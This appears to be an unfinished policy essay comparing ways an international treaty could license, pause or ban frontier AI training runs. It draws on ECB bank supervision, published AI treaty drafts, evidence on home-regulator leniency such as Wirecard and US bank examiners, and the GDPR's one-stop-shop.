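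The euro-area rule that places the three largest banks in each country under central supervision would work badly for frontier AI. Most countries have no frontier developer, so the central regulator would spend time on small companies that pose little danger.

### Five companies and little to delegate

The ECB leaves the supervision of more than 1,800 banking groups to national authorities. There are about five frontier AI developers, so a threshold low enough to cover the dangerous ones would probably cover them all. The international body would then license every frontier developer, leaving none to national regulators.

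National regulators would lose control of the decisions that governments care about most, but they could still license smaller developers, audit data centres and supervise companies that adapt existing models for particular uses. They would also supply members of the joint teams, so each country would keep some expertise in case the central regulator failed or a state left the treaty.

The companies' nationalities make central licensing harder to accept in AI than in banking. France had 12 of the 111 significant banks in the ECB's 2025 statistics, and Spain and Italy had ten each, so no government could easily claim that the ECB existed only to control that country's banks. Most leading AI developers are American, so the US government could make that complaint about a central AI regulator.

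A regulator with five companies would also have trouble staying independent of them. Banks pay the ECB fees for its supervision, and a similar arrangement would protect an AI regulator from governments that wanted to withhold funding. But if five developers paid equal fees, the departure of one would cost the regulator a fifth of its budget.

### Law, a court and a rescue fund

The euro area already had a large body of common banking law. Even so, some EU banking rules take effect through national legislation, and the ECB has to apply each country's version. A world AI regulator would start without a common rulebook. Unless governments agreed on licensing standards first, the regulator would choose the rules as well as apply them, which would make the fear of a political veto more reasonable.

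The EU also had a court whose judgments its members generally obey, and a parliament that can question the ECB. Germany's constitutional court was uneasy about giving so much power to officials who don't take instructions from elected governments. It accepted the arrangement because of safeguards such as judicial review and regular reports to parliaments. An AI treaty could create a court, as the seabed treaty did, but there is no world parliament to question the regulator.

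The prospect of financial help made it easier for euro-area countries to agree on central supervision. In June 2012 their leaders said that the common rescue fund could put capital directly into banks once there was an effective single supervisor. Countries with weak banks could hope for help, and the countries paying for it had a reason to insist on central supervision. An AI treaty might offer shared computing power, access to models or insurance against accidents. These benefits could attract many of the states that would receive them, but would probably appeal less to the United States, which already has the companies and the computers.

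The regulation also offers a looser arrangement to EU members outside the euro, which can enter "close cooperation" with the ECB under Article 7. The national authority still issues the decisions, but national law must oblige it to do what the ECB asks. The country can ask to leave after three years. If it objects to a draft decision and the ECB insists, it can leave at once and ignore that decision, but must then wait three years before rejoining.

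This arrangement would be a more realistic starting point for AI because no foreign body would give direct orders to a company, but a powerful state could easily avoid complying whenever it mattered.

### The training run under a central regulator

Suppose States A, B and C have all joined and the developer in A is above the threshold. The central regulator now supervises that developer through a joint team that already knows its earlier models and their test results.

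If licensing follows Article 14, A's regulator sends the central regulator a draft approval for the 10^27 FLOP run, and the central regulator has at most 20 working days to object. Its grounds for objecting depend on the common standard. It can object if the developer has to show that the run is safe, because the ambiguous results don't show that. If the regulator has to show that the run is dangerous, the results don't justify an objection, and the run goes ahead.

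The treaty could instead remove A from the decision, but that would lose the protection of a second review. A second review is useful even when the central regulator is better than A, as long as a missed deadline doesn't count as approval.

C has no veto, but the central regulator is supposed to protect C's people as much as A's. If a checkpoint looks dangerous, the joint team can order the developer to stop, and B's authorities must help enforce the order at the data centre.

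The central regulator could use its take-over power on a developer below the threshold, but not immediately. At the pace of the PNB Banka case, the take-over would come 31 days after the notice, when the training run would be more than a quarter complete. An AI treaty should let the central regulator pause the run on the day it gives notice.

Under terms like those in Article 7, A could respond to a refusal by leaving and letting the developer train at home. The three-year wait before rejoining would be a weak penalty, because the developer could finish this run and several more in that time.

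## How published AI treaty drafts divide the power

No government has adopted a treaty that licenses or limits frontier training runs, but researchers and campaigners have written several drafts. The longest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. They fear that AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task would wipe out humanity if companies built it with today's methods. They say they aren't experts in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses.

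*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of that agreement's wording but gives the final say to different governments. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that relies on national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft that leaves most of the work to each state. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the advocacy group ControlAI, is a plan for national regulators that covers the licensing most of the treaties leave out.

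| Power | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | Scholefield and colleagues | ControlAI | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | International staff, subject to a US or Chinese veto | International staff propose, council majority approves | National institutes set the threshold | National safety board | Treaty sets the thresholds, states write the rules |
| Examine | International staff, with US and Chinese inspectors | International staff | National institutes and private auditors | National regulator | Each state |
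| Decide | US and Chinese inspectors, who must both approve | International staff, whose silence counts as approval | National institutes judge the risk | National regulator | Each state |
| Monitor | International staff and the two governments | International staff | National institutes and cloud companies | National regulator and data centres | Each state, until it agrees on an agency |
| Suspend | International staff, subject to a US or Chinese veto | International staff | Each state, when the institutes find too much risk | National safety board | Each state |
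| Punish | States, sometimes at the council's request | States, sometimes at the council's request | Each state | National regulator | Each state |
| Make someone pay for harm | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### Banning the frontier instead of licensing it

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already been trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 cites an estimate that about 30 models had used more than 10^25 by 2025. No regulator could therefore license an ordinary frontier run. Companies could keep running the models they already had, but couldn't use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further.

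A ban leaves much less room for rubber-stamping, because an inspector only has to count operations, which is easier than interpreting ambiguous test results. But a ban also blocks safe models. The MIRI team accepts this because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

A fixed cap would go out of date, because the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, according to research the team cites. The agreement therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and lets its international staff, the Coalition Technical Body, propose a lower cap.

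The Coalition Technical Body could make exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the cap. Its Director-General would have to consider the activity safe, and either the United States or China could veto the exception.

The *If Anyone Builds It* draft has the same cap, but an exception needs two-thirds of a 15-member council, so any six members could block it. Oddly, the council could raise the cap for everyone by a simple majority if the Director-General proposed it. A very large increase might count as an amendment to the treaty, which any member state can block, but the draft sets no threshold for this.

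Miotti also set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, with national regulation starting at 10^21. In a companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil proposed that the United States and Britain introduce national caps first. Most of the leading AI powers would then sign a treaty within 12 months of Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, a timetable that proved far too optimistic.

Under that plan, an international body called MAGIC would enforce the cap. According to Scholefield and colleagues, it would also develop the models that nobody else was allowed to train. They describe several similar ideas, such as Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, which reserves models above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and bans everything above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

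A joint laboratory would reduce competition between companies, but someone would still have to license it. If the same organisation built the models and judged their safety, it could approve its own work without proper scrutiny. Scholefield and colleagues propose no exemption for an international laboratory.

### Who approves the smaller runs?

Scher and colleagues do have a licensing system for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP:

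1. The state where the run will take place reports it to the Coalition Technical Body, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP.
2. The body's staff review the material at the data centre or through a secure system. They can deny the run if they don't get enough access.
3. Inspectors representing the United States and China, both physically present at the data centre, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.
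4. Both must approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes.
5. During training, the staff can ask for checkpoints and order a pause if they find something worrying.

Under this arrangement, an American developer would need approval from both the United States and China. A French developer would need permission from the same two governments, while French inspectors would have no formal role. The Coalition Technical Body would also pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing, which could put off countries that want to build their own AI industries.

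The paper's commentary describes this system as "reporting but not approval", but the article itself clearly requires approval, and MIRI's summary describes it that way too. The phrase may be left over from an earlier version, since the paper also mentions an "International Superintelligence Agency", which exists only in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft.

Under Article IV of the draft, a run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. However, the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, so an official could hold up an application for years. The developer's government could appeal to the agency's director or to the council.

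The draft lets the agency deny a run if its staff don't get enough access to the data, but it doesn't specify which safety concerns would justify a refusal. The agency would keep the details of each run confidential unless it found a violation. That protects developers better than automatic disclosure to the United States and China, although governments would still have to trust the agency's staff.

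Under Miotti's draft, each state would decide whether to approve training runs below the cap. Developers would have to show that they were following suitable rules, such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. The draft commits states to later negotiations on an international agency to verify that they meet their obligations, and on a protocol for investigations by independent evaluators. It therefore doesn't settle how anyone would check whether a national regulator had examined the evidence properly.

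ControlAI describes national licensing in more detail and proposes three licences. A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP. A data centre that could perform more than 10^17 operations a second would need a compute licence and would have to check its customers' identities. A company that built applications on a licensed model would need an application licence, which it would get automatically unless it made the model significantly more capable.

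The compute licence covers fairly small data centres. At 10^17 operations a second, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take more than three years. A regulator that compared the data centres' records could therefore detect developers who split a large run between several sites.

ControlAI's threshold for a training licence is ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. ControlAI would also prohibit some kinds of AI at any size, including systems that surpass humans at general tasks and systems that improve other AI systems. A frontier developer would therefore have to show that it qualified for a licence and that its model wasn't of a prohibited kind.

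### Stopping a run that has started

The MIRI team's agreement would make it easier to stop a training run from starting than to interrupt it. China could refuse to approve an American run, but once training began, the United States could veto an order to pause it. China could also veto an order to pause its own developers' runs. The agreement doesn't specify, but should, whether an inspector can withdraw an approval after seeing a bad checkpoint.

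Pausing a run might also be impractical in the largest data centres. A data centre that sustains 10^20 operations a second would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours. On 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at half their rated speed, the same run would take about 23 days. A pause order is useful in the slower case, but control over runs in a large data centre depends almost entirely on the approval beforehand.

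The *If Anyone Builds It* draft lets the international agency pause a training run until the agency considers it safe to continue. No government has a veto, so the agency could stop a run that the home state wanted. The draft sets no time limit on the pause. It also creates no special appeal, so a government that suspected political motives would have to use the general dispute procedure.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is less clear about who could stop a training run. The paper's abstract gives the network of national institutes the authority to pause development. But under the detailed recommendations, the states "should ensure" a pause if the institutes find an unacceptable risk, and are ultimately responsible for enforcement. A home state that disagreed with the institutes could therefore ignore them.

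Scholefield and colleagues also don't explain how the institutes would reach a decision. If they all had to agree, the home state's institute could block a pause to protect a national champion. If any one of them could order a pause, a rival's institute could stop a safe run. A majority vote would reduce both problems, but the treaty would have to specify which institutes could vote. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. They consider Chinese participation essential, but China had no single official institute at the time.

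Even a fair vote might depend on evidence from the developer's home state. According to the paper, an institute may get the deepest access only to models developed in its own country, and the others would then have to accept its results. A careless examination by that institute could mislead the whole network.

Under ControlAI's plan, a national safety board could order a developer to shut down a model, and the regulator could revoke the developer's licences and delete its systems. No foreign government could order a shutdown. The plan mentions "global safety standards" but doesn't specify who would write them or what one regulator could do about another's mistake.

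Miotti's draft requires each state to develop and test an emergency plan for halting a training run before it crosses the cap or immediately afterwards. This is sensible, because a government that wants to stop a run may not know how to do it quickly, but it doesn't constrain a government that wants the run to continue. Other states could consult that government or report it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

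### Two governments or fifteen?

Scher and colleagues put an Executive Council in charge of their agreement. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, which would both have to agree on every new measure and could admit other countries later. The team argues that these two governments lead in AI, that neither would accept an agreement it couldn't control, and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

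The unanimity requirement makes it hard to discipline either the United States or China. If China suspected a secret American data centre, it could request a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site), but the United States could block it. The council also decides whether a country has violated the agreement, and the text doesn't require the accused member to step aside.

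The agreement partly makes up for this with other sources of information. Inspectors or monitoring equipment would watch declared data centres continuously, both governments would use their own intelligence services, and whistleblowers could get asylum abroad. China might therefore discover an illegal American run but be unable to get the council to condemn it.

The *If Anyone Builds It* draft gives the five permanent members of the UN Security Council a seat each and fills the other ten seats by election. Each member has one vote, and eight votes can approve an inspection, so the ten elected members could order one even if all five permanent members objected. The inspected country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, but it could reject individual inspectors, as it could under the MIRI team's agreement.

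This council would be much better at preventing a powerful state from protecting its own company, but it would be much harder to create, because the United States and China would have to let smaller countries outvote them on matters they see as national security.

The two texts also give the other members very different power over amendments. The United States and China could amend the MIRI team's agreement for everyone without another country's consent. A country that objected could leave, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. In the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, any member state could block an amendment, which protects small countries but could make it impossible to correct a bad rule.

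If diplomacy fails, both texts authorise states to act against anyone trying to build superintelligence. A state with credible evidence could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage computers, seize chips or attack a data centre. It would have to limit the attack to what was needed to address the danger and explain its reasons publicly. The council would review the action, but under the unanimity rule, the United States or China could block any criticism of its own attack.

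Other states can still stop a training run after the home state's veto, but only if they have the military power to do it. A small country couldn't use force against the United States, and a Chinese attack on an American data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues argue that states already have the option of using force, and that spelling out the conditions for using it would deter violations and limit abuse.

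They also mention a less violent option that they left out of the agreement. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's chip clusters to shut them down permanently. Each could then stop an illegal run without the council's approval. Neither is likely to accept this soon, since a false alarm or a stolen code could destroy a large part of its AI industry.

MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the full agreement at once. It suggests that the United States and China start with joint promises, such as not using AI to attack critical infrastructure, and later notify each other of major training runs and test ways to verify limits. Mutual notification seems the most achievable of these steps, but it would leave both governments free to approve whatever they liked.

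### What would national regulators still do?

The MIRI team's agreement would require each country to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the limits on research. The agency would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish those who did banned work, and set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries, but it wouldn't license training runs.

National authorities would also have to find the chips. Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared facility. The authorities could use sales records, electricity data and interviews to find unreported clusters. Foreign governments would need to check this work, since a state that wanted to train a model secretly could deliberately overlook its own data centre.

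The *If Anyone Builds It* draft gives domestic agencies the same limited role. Under both drafts, the officials who know a developer best might have no formal part in approving its training runs. In euro-area banking, by contrast, the national authority examines each licence application first. A treaty could require the home regulator's approval as well, though under the MIRI team's agreement a training run would then need three approvals in most countries.

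### Who decides when the ban ends?

A government that accepts a temporary ban will want to know how it ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that researchers have paid little attention to this question. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he examined specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of solving safety problems and a consensus among experts that the methods work. But the Executive Council would have to agree unanimously, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in place after the danger had passed, perhaps because it expected to fall behind once training resumed.

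Miotti would let the future international agency lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build and use such systems safely. The agency would also research these systems, so it would be judging its own progress. The draft doesn't require an outside review.

Finke considers asking a council of experts to estimate the risk of catastrophe, but notes that governments might disagree with the experts about which risks matter and how cautious to be. Governments might also see such a council as a threat to their sovereignty. A narrower question, such as whether researchers have solved a particular list of safety problems, would be easier to settle. But the list would be hard to choose, because developers would have a strong incentive to satisfy its wording without making their models safe.

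Finke recommends that the original limits last for a fixed period. A new organisation, created by the signatories at the start, would then specify the conditions for safe development. He would also allow a country to leave in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. A longer notice period could let a country outside the agreement catch up before a member was free to respond.

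Raising the cap would bring back the original licensing problem. If the limit rose from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP and the approval system stayed the same, American and Chinese inspectors would be licensing models worth billions of dollars. They would have much more reason to delay a rival's training run, or to approve it in exchange for the same favour.

### The 10^27 FLOP run under these drafts

The run in State A's example is 1,000 times over the cap in both MIRI-style drafts, so the ambiguous test results don't matter. State B would have to keep the run out of its data centre. If B let it start, the run would cross the 10^24 limit in less than three hours, so an inspector on site would have to act almost immediately. State C could present evidence and ask for an inspection, but under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, A could block the inspection if A were the United States or China.

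Miotti's treaty also prohibits the run, but C would have to rely on A and B to stop it. ControlAI's plan would let A's regulator approve the run. B could still refuse it if B had a similar law and the data centre broke the terms of its compute licence.

Ambiguous results matter most under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It calls for the institutes to be convinced that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires states to pause the run only if the institutes find that it does. If the results support neither conclusion, the treaty doesn't settle who has the burden of proof.

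## Do home regulators favour national champions? Evidence from finance

Most proposals to give foreigners a say over AI licences assume that a home regulator will be lenient with its own companies. Frontier AI has had too few licensing decisions to test this. Banking offers better evidence, because two regulators have sometimes examined the same bank under the same rules, and economists can compare what they did.

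### Two examiners, one bank

Differences in the ratings regulators give prove little about how strict they are, since risky banks may choose the regulator they expect to be more lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by comparing the ratings that two regulators give the same banks. American banks with a state licence answer to both a state and a federal regulator. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining most of the healthy banks, every 12 or 18 months. The bank can't choose who comes next, and neither regulator can wait for a bad year. If federal examiners consistently give worse ratings, the difference very probably comes from the examiners rather than the banks.

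Examiners give each bank an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on its capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements. Between 1996 and 2010 the changes in overall ratings divided as follows:

| Change in rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

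On average, ratings got worse after a federal examination and recovered after a state one. The gap was widest in the ratings of management, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

The banks' later performance suggests that the federal examiners were not simply too harsh. A bank with a one-standard-deviation (a common measure of variation) larger past gap between its federal and state ratings was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank", rated 4 or 5. State regulators were also more lenient relative to federal ones in states where more banks failed. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks lent less under federal examiners. They acknowledge that these findings do not prove that leniency caused the failures.

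The banks were mostly small, with average assets of roughly $100 million to $160 million in 1996, so the study measures local leniency rather than favours to national champions. But state regulators were more lenient towards the larger banks in the sample.

Both regulators had supervised these banks every year before the rotation began. When they started taking turns, the banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed. An AI treaty that sent international examiners to every second training run would probably also lose some strictness.

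Federal regulators can be lenient too. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $300 billion in assets, was supervised by two federal agencies when it failed in 2008. A congressional investigation attributed the failure largely to delayed action caused by the agencies' inconsistent oversight. The mortgage lender Countrywide had moved to one of those agencies in 2007, when its previous federal regulators were becoming more critical of its lending.

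### What changed when the ECB took over

Large banks use models to give each loan a risk weight. The higher the weight, the more capital the bank must hold, so a lenient supervisor can help a bank by accepting low weights.

Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, studied companies that borrowed from at least two German banks, one that moved to ECB supervision and one that stayed with the national supervisor. Because the borrower was the same, a change in its finances should have affected both banks' risk weights. After the move, risk weights at the ECB-supervised banks rose by about 7 percentage points relative to the others. With a capital requirement of 10.5%, that means about €735,000 more capital for a €100 million loan. Loss rates on the loans had not changed, so the banks had not simply started making riskier loans.

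Before the ECB took over supervision, the large banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than the small banks did for loans to the same company, even though their loss rates were 0.6 points higher. National supervisors accepted this. The difference disappeared under the ECB, which is good evidence that the biggest banks had been getting favourable treatment at home.

Supervisors' nationality also seems to matter within the ECB's joint teams. Among banks of similar size and complexity, those with a smaller share of domestic supervisors in their team reported higher risk weights. A joint team for an AI developer could therefore be less strict if the home state supplied most of its members.

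Central supervision also had drawbacks. Banks supervised by the ECB became worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones among their safer loans, while the models of banks under national supervision improved. Haselmann and colleagues conclude that the ECB treated banks more equally but knew less about them.

The riskiest companies also turned to small banks, which the ECB didn't supervise directly. The large banks cut their lending to the same company by about 10% more than the small banks did. Companies that had relied on the large banks lost sales and jobs compared with others.

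*Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking*, which uses loan data from 15 European credit registers, is more favourable to central supervision. It finds that central supervision reduced lending to high-risk companies but increased it to companies without overdue loans, especially by banks in financially stressed countries. The lost lending in Germany may therefore not be typical. The study identifies the quality of a country's institutions as one of the mechanisms behind these effects, so the effect of a central supervisor may depend a good deal on which national supervisor it replaces.

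### Wirecard: protecting the company from its critics

Wirecard was a payments company based near Munich that joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading shares, in September 2018. Two bodies were responsible for checking its accounts. FREP, a private-sector panel, examined them first. BaFin, the German financial regulator, could order an examination, and could take one over if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work.

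The Financial Times had questioned Wirecard's accounting since 2015. FREP examined the 2014 accounts, heard from a whistleblower, and decided in December 2016 that nothing indicated an error. It didn't select any of the next three annual reports for examination, according to ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020). (ESMA, the European Securities and Markets Authority, coordinates the EU's national market regulators.)

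On 30 January 2019 the Financial Times reported suspected forgery at Wirecard's Singapore business, and the company lost 40% of its market value in about two weeks. BaFin asked FREP to examine the latest half-year accounts, but it also investigated whether traders were manipulating the share price. On 18 February it imposed a two-month ban on new short positions, which are bets that a share will fall. BaFin's *General Administrative Act of the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority* (2019) justified the ban partly by citing Wirecard's "importance for the economy". In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against traders and two journalists on suspicion of market manipulation.

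The ban had already passed an international check. BaFin notified ESMA on 17 February, and the *Opinion of the European Securities and Markets Authority of 18 February 2019* (2019) called the ban appropriate, necessary and proportionate. ESMA did notice the argument's weak point, writing that the falling price threatened market confidence if it wasn't caused by real information about Wirecard. But EU law gave ESMA only 24 hours to respond, and it relied largely on BaFin's account of events. An international AI regulator in that position would probably repeat the home regulator's mistake.

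In October 2019 the Financial Times published further allegations, and Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate them. FREP decided to wait for KPMG's results before finishing its own examination. As late as 14 May 2020, BaFin had no substantial doubts about FREP's work. On 2 June BaFin filed a complaint against Wirecard itself over misleading announcements. On 22 June Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably didn't exist. It filed for insolvency three days later, 16 months after the ban on short positions.

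ESMA's peer review found that both bodies had enough skilled staff. It identified a "heightened risk" that the finance ministry had influenced BaFin, which reported to the ministry often and in detail, sometimes before acting. But it found no concrete evidence of such influence. Some BaFin employees who dealt with market abuse had traded Wirecard securities, and BaFin didn't have a full record of what shares its staff owned.

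Many of the other failures were more mundane. BaFin's accounting team missed relevant press articles, and secrecy rules made it harder for the two bodies to share information. ESMA had already pointed out the secrecy problem in a 2017 peer review. The 2020 review focused on how accounts were checked, so it did not reassess the short-selling ban that ESMA had endorsed.

The Wirecard case is good evidence that a regulator can mistake criticism of a national champion for an attack on the market, but much weaker evidence of why BaFin did so. If an AI treaty let an international panel step in only after a sham review, the panel might well clear a regulator that acted as BaFin did, since the Wirecard case involved real examinations, qualified staff and no proof of political interference.

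### Why a home regulator might be lenient

The reason for leniency matters because a rule against conflicts of interest, for example, would not stop an honest official from being lenient out of worry about unemployment.

Capture means a company has won over its regulator, perhaps through lobbying or the prospect of a job. An early draft of the American study (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) named capture as a partial explanation. The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* found no support for regulators' self-interest as an explanation. States with more corruption did not have more lenient bank examiners. States whose examiners often moved to jobs in finance were stricter, possibly because they had better examiners.

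The German evidence is more suggestive of capture. National supervisors favoured large banks, which have more resources for lobbying, but not banks with high losses, which a supervisor worried about the local economy would have had reason to protect. But large banks are also harder to understand and employ more people, and either could explain why supervisors favoured them.

Concern for the local economy had the largest measured effect in the United States. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings grew by about 50%. State regulators were therefore most lenient when banks were most likely to need strict supervision. Agarwal and colleagues suggest automatic triggers that bring in a more distant regulator, especially in hard times and for large banks. An AI treaty could include a similar trigger for when a developer's survival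 depends on a single licence.

A home regulator may also be lenient because much of the harm would fall abroad. Suppose a training run would bring State A $2 billion in benefits and cause $5 billion in expected harm, a fifth of it in A. State A gains $2 billion and loses $1 billion, so its government approves the run, although the world as a whole loses $3 billion. This can happen without corruption or incompetence. For AI, it may be the most important of these reasons for leniency. Haselmann and colleagues mention it as a theoretical argument for central supervision, but neither their study nor the American one measures it.

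Lack of skill can look like favouritism, because an examiner who can't find a problem has no grounds for refusing a licence. American states that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were less lenient. The number of examiners per bank made no measurable difference. An AI regulator might therefore gain more from a few excellent testers than from a large staff. The ECB, too, may have been stricter partly because it had better staff. If so, that would be a reason to improve national regulators before replacing them. But lack of skill can't be the whole explanation, because ESMA rated the people who dealt with Wirecard as skilled.

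### When the centre decides and the home regulator inspects

A central regulator often depends on national officials for its information. Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2017), in *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, built a mathematical model of this arrangement:

1. A bank chooses how much risk to take. Riskier investments pay more if they succeed, and others bear part of the loss if they fail, so the bank takes too much risk.
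2. The local supervisor decides how hard to inspect. More effort makes it more likely to discover the bank's true risk, but each further improvement costs more than the last.
3. The local supervisor must pass on whatever it finds. The central supervisor then decides whether to intervene, which it can't do without that information.
4. The local supervisor is less keen on intervention, for example because its country could lose a national champion.

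The inspection succeeds with probability *e* and costs *ce*²/2, and the local supervisor expects a benefit *B* if it succeeds. The local supervisor maximises *eB* − *ce*²/2 by choosing *e* = *B*/*c*. The effect of a tougher central supervisor on *e* therefore depends on how it changes *B*.

It has two opposing effects on *B*. Fewer banks find it worthwhile to meet a stricter standard, so there are more offenders for the local supervisor to catch. But the central supervisor intervenes in banks that the local one would prefer to leave alone, which makes catching offenders less attractive to the local supervisor. The example below simplifies the model and uses invented figures, with *c* = 2.

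| Who decides | Banks breaking the standard | Local supervisor's average benefit from catching one | *B* | Chance that an inspection succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local supervisor | 20% | 4 | 0.8 | 40% |
| Slightly tougher central supervisor | 30% | 3.5 | 1.05 | 53% |
| Much tougher central supervisor | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |

A slightly tougher central supervisor thus gets more information, but a much tougher one gets less. Carletti and colleagues show that banks under a much tougher supervisor may take more risk overall, despite the higher standard, because they are less likely to be caught.

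The loss of information in Germany is consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it, since a distant supervisor might also know less because it uses the same methods everywhere. The model may be too optimistic, because it assumes that local supervisors pass on everything they find, when in practice they could write a vague report.

The problem would be serious for an AI treaty in which the home regulator examines the model and an international body decides. If State A badly wanted its 10^27 FLOP training run to go ahead, its regulator could run only the easier tests. The international body would receive an accurate file with little in it and couldn't tell whether the model was safe or the inspectors had avoided looking for dangers.

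The ECB's joint teams and its power to take over supervision are a partial remedy, but a regulator needs independent information to use such a power well. BaFin could have taken over FREP's examination of Wirecard, but FREP sent it too little information to judge whether it had grounds to. An international AI regulator would need its own staff inside the developer before it had any reason to suspect a problem.

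### How much of this applies to AI?

Home regulators will probably be at least as lenient with AI as they have been with banks. In the United States, the gap between examiners was widest where they had to rely on judgement, and interpreting a dangerous-capability test requires a lot of judgement. Regulators in both countries were also more lenient with larger banks, and frontier developers are large companies that their governments want to succeed.

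The shift of risky lending to smaller banks suggests that risky AI development could move to smaller developers if a treaty covers only the biggest ones. In banking this shift may be tolerable, since a small bank is usually easier to wind up when it fails. But a dangerous model from a small developer could do as much harm as one from a large developer.

Leniency would be much harder to measure in AI. If home examiners objected to 5% of training runs and international examiners to 10%, a study would need about 430 reviews by each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. If the two groups took turns reviewing 20 runs a year, that would take more than 40 years.

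A treaty could provide an answer sooner by requiring both sides to grade the same test results without seeing each other's grades. If 20 models a year each went through 50 tests, that would produce 1,000 pairs of grades annually. Grades for the same model would tend to be similar, so the evidence would be weaker than 1,000 independent pairs would provide, but a consistent gap between the two sides should still become visible within a few years.

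That would show which side was more lenient, but not which was right. Economists could check bank examiners' ratings against later bank failures, but a model that has caused no disaster may still have been unsafe. The best available substitute is probably to record dangerous abilities found after a model is approved, and to check which examiners had noticed signs of them.

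## Can one home regulator act for everyone? Ireland and the GDPR

Under the EU's data protection law, one national regulator handles a company on behalf of every member state. Regulators in other countries can object to its decision before it becomes final, and a European board settles any dispute. The board publishes its rulings, so outsiders can compare what the home regulator first proposed with what it did after other countries objected.

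The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits how organisations use personal data. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Under an arrangement called the one-stop-shop, a company that operates across the EU deals with a single lead regulator in the country where it has its main establishment (normally its European headquarters). Google, Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X all have their main establishment in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises them for the whole EU.

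Under this arrangement, a company faces one investigation instead of 27, and two countries can't give it contradictory orders. Someone in Austria can still complain to the Austrian regulator, which passes the case to Ireland and has a say in the outcome. A receiving state has less say under mutual recognition. A similar arrangement for AI might suit countries that can't afford to examine every frontier model but don't want to accept a foreign licence without reviewing it.

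### From a draft to a binding decision

A large case goes through these steps:

1. **Choosing the lead.** Article 56 gives the case to the regulator of the main establishment. Another regulator can handle a purely local matter, but it must first tell the lead regulator, which has three weeks to decide whether to take the case itself.
2. **Draft decision.** Under Article 60, the lead regulator investigates and sends the others a draft. It must do this "without delay", but the article sets no number of days.
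3. **Objections.** The others have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If they don't, the law treats them as agreeing and the decision binds them. If the lead regulator accepts an objection, it sends a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond.
4. **Binding decision.** If it rejects the objection, Article 65 sends the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national regulators sit. The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months in a complex case. After that, a simple majority is enough.
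5. **Final decision.** The lead regulator has one month to issue a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

The European Data Protection Board (2025) explains that it must rule whenever a lead regulator issues a draft decision and doesn't follow other regulators' objections to it. The other regulators cannot object until the lead regulator issues a draft.

Article 66 allows an exception to this in emergencies. A regulator can impose urgent measures in its own territory for up to three months. It can also ask the Board for an urgent binding decision if the lead regulator has failed to act, and the Board then has two weeks to decide by simple majority.

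Norway, which applies the GDPR without being in the EU, used both powers in 2023. In January the DPC had ordered Meta to find a lawful basis for its targeted advertising within three months. In July the Norwegian regulator decided that Meta still had no lawful basis and temporarily banned much of this advertising in Norway. In October the Board told Ireland to extend the ban across Europe. The emergency procedure worked, but more than three months passed between the Norwegian ban and the Board's decision.

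### How far the fines rose

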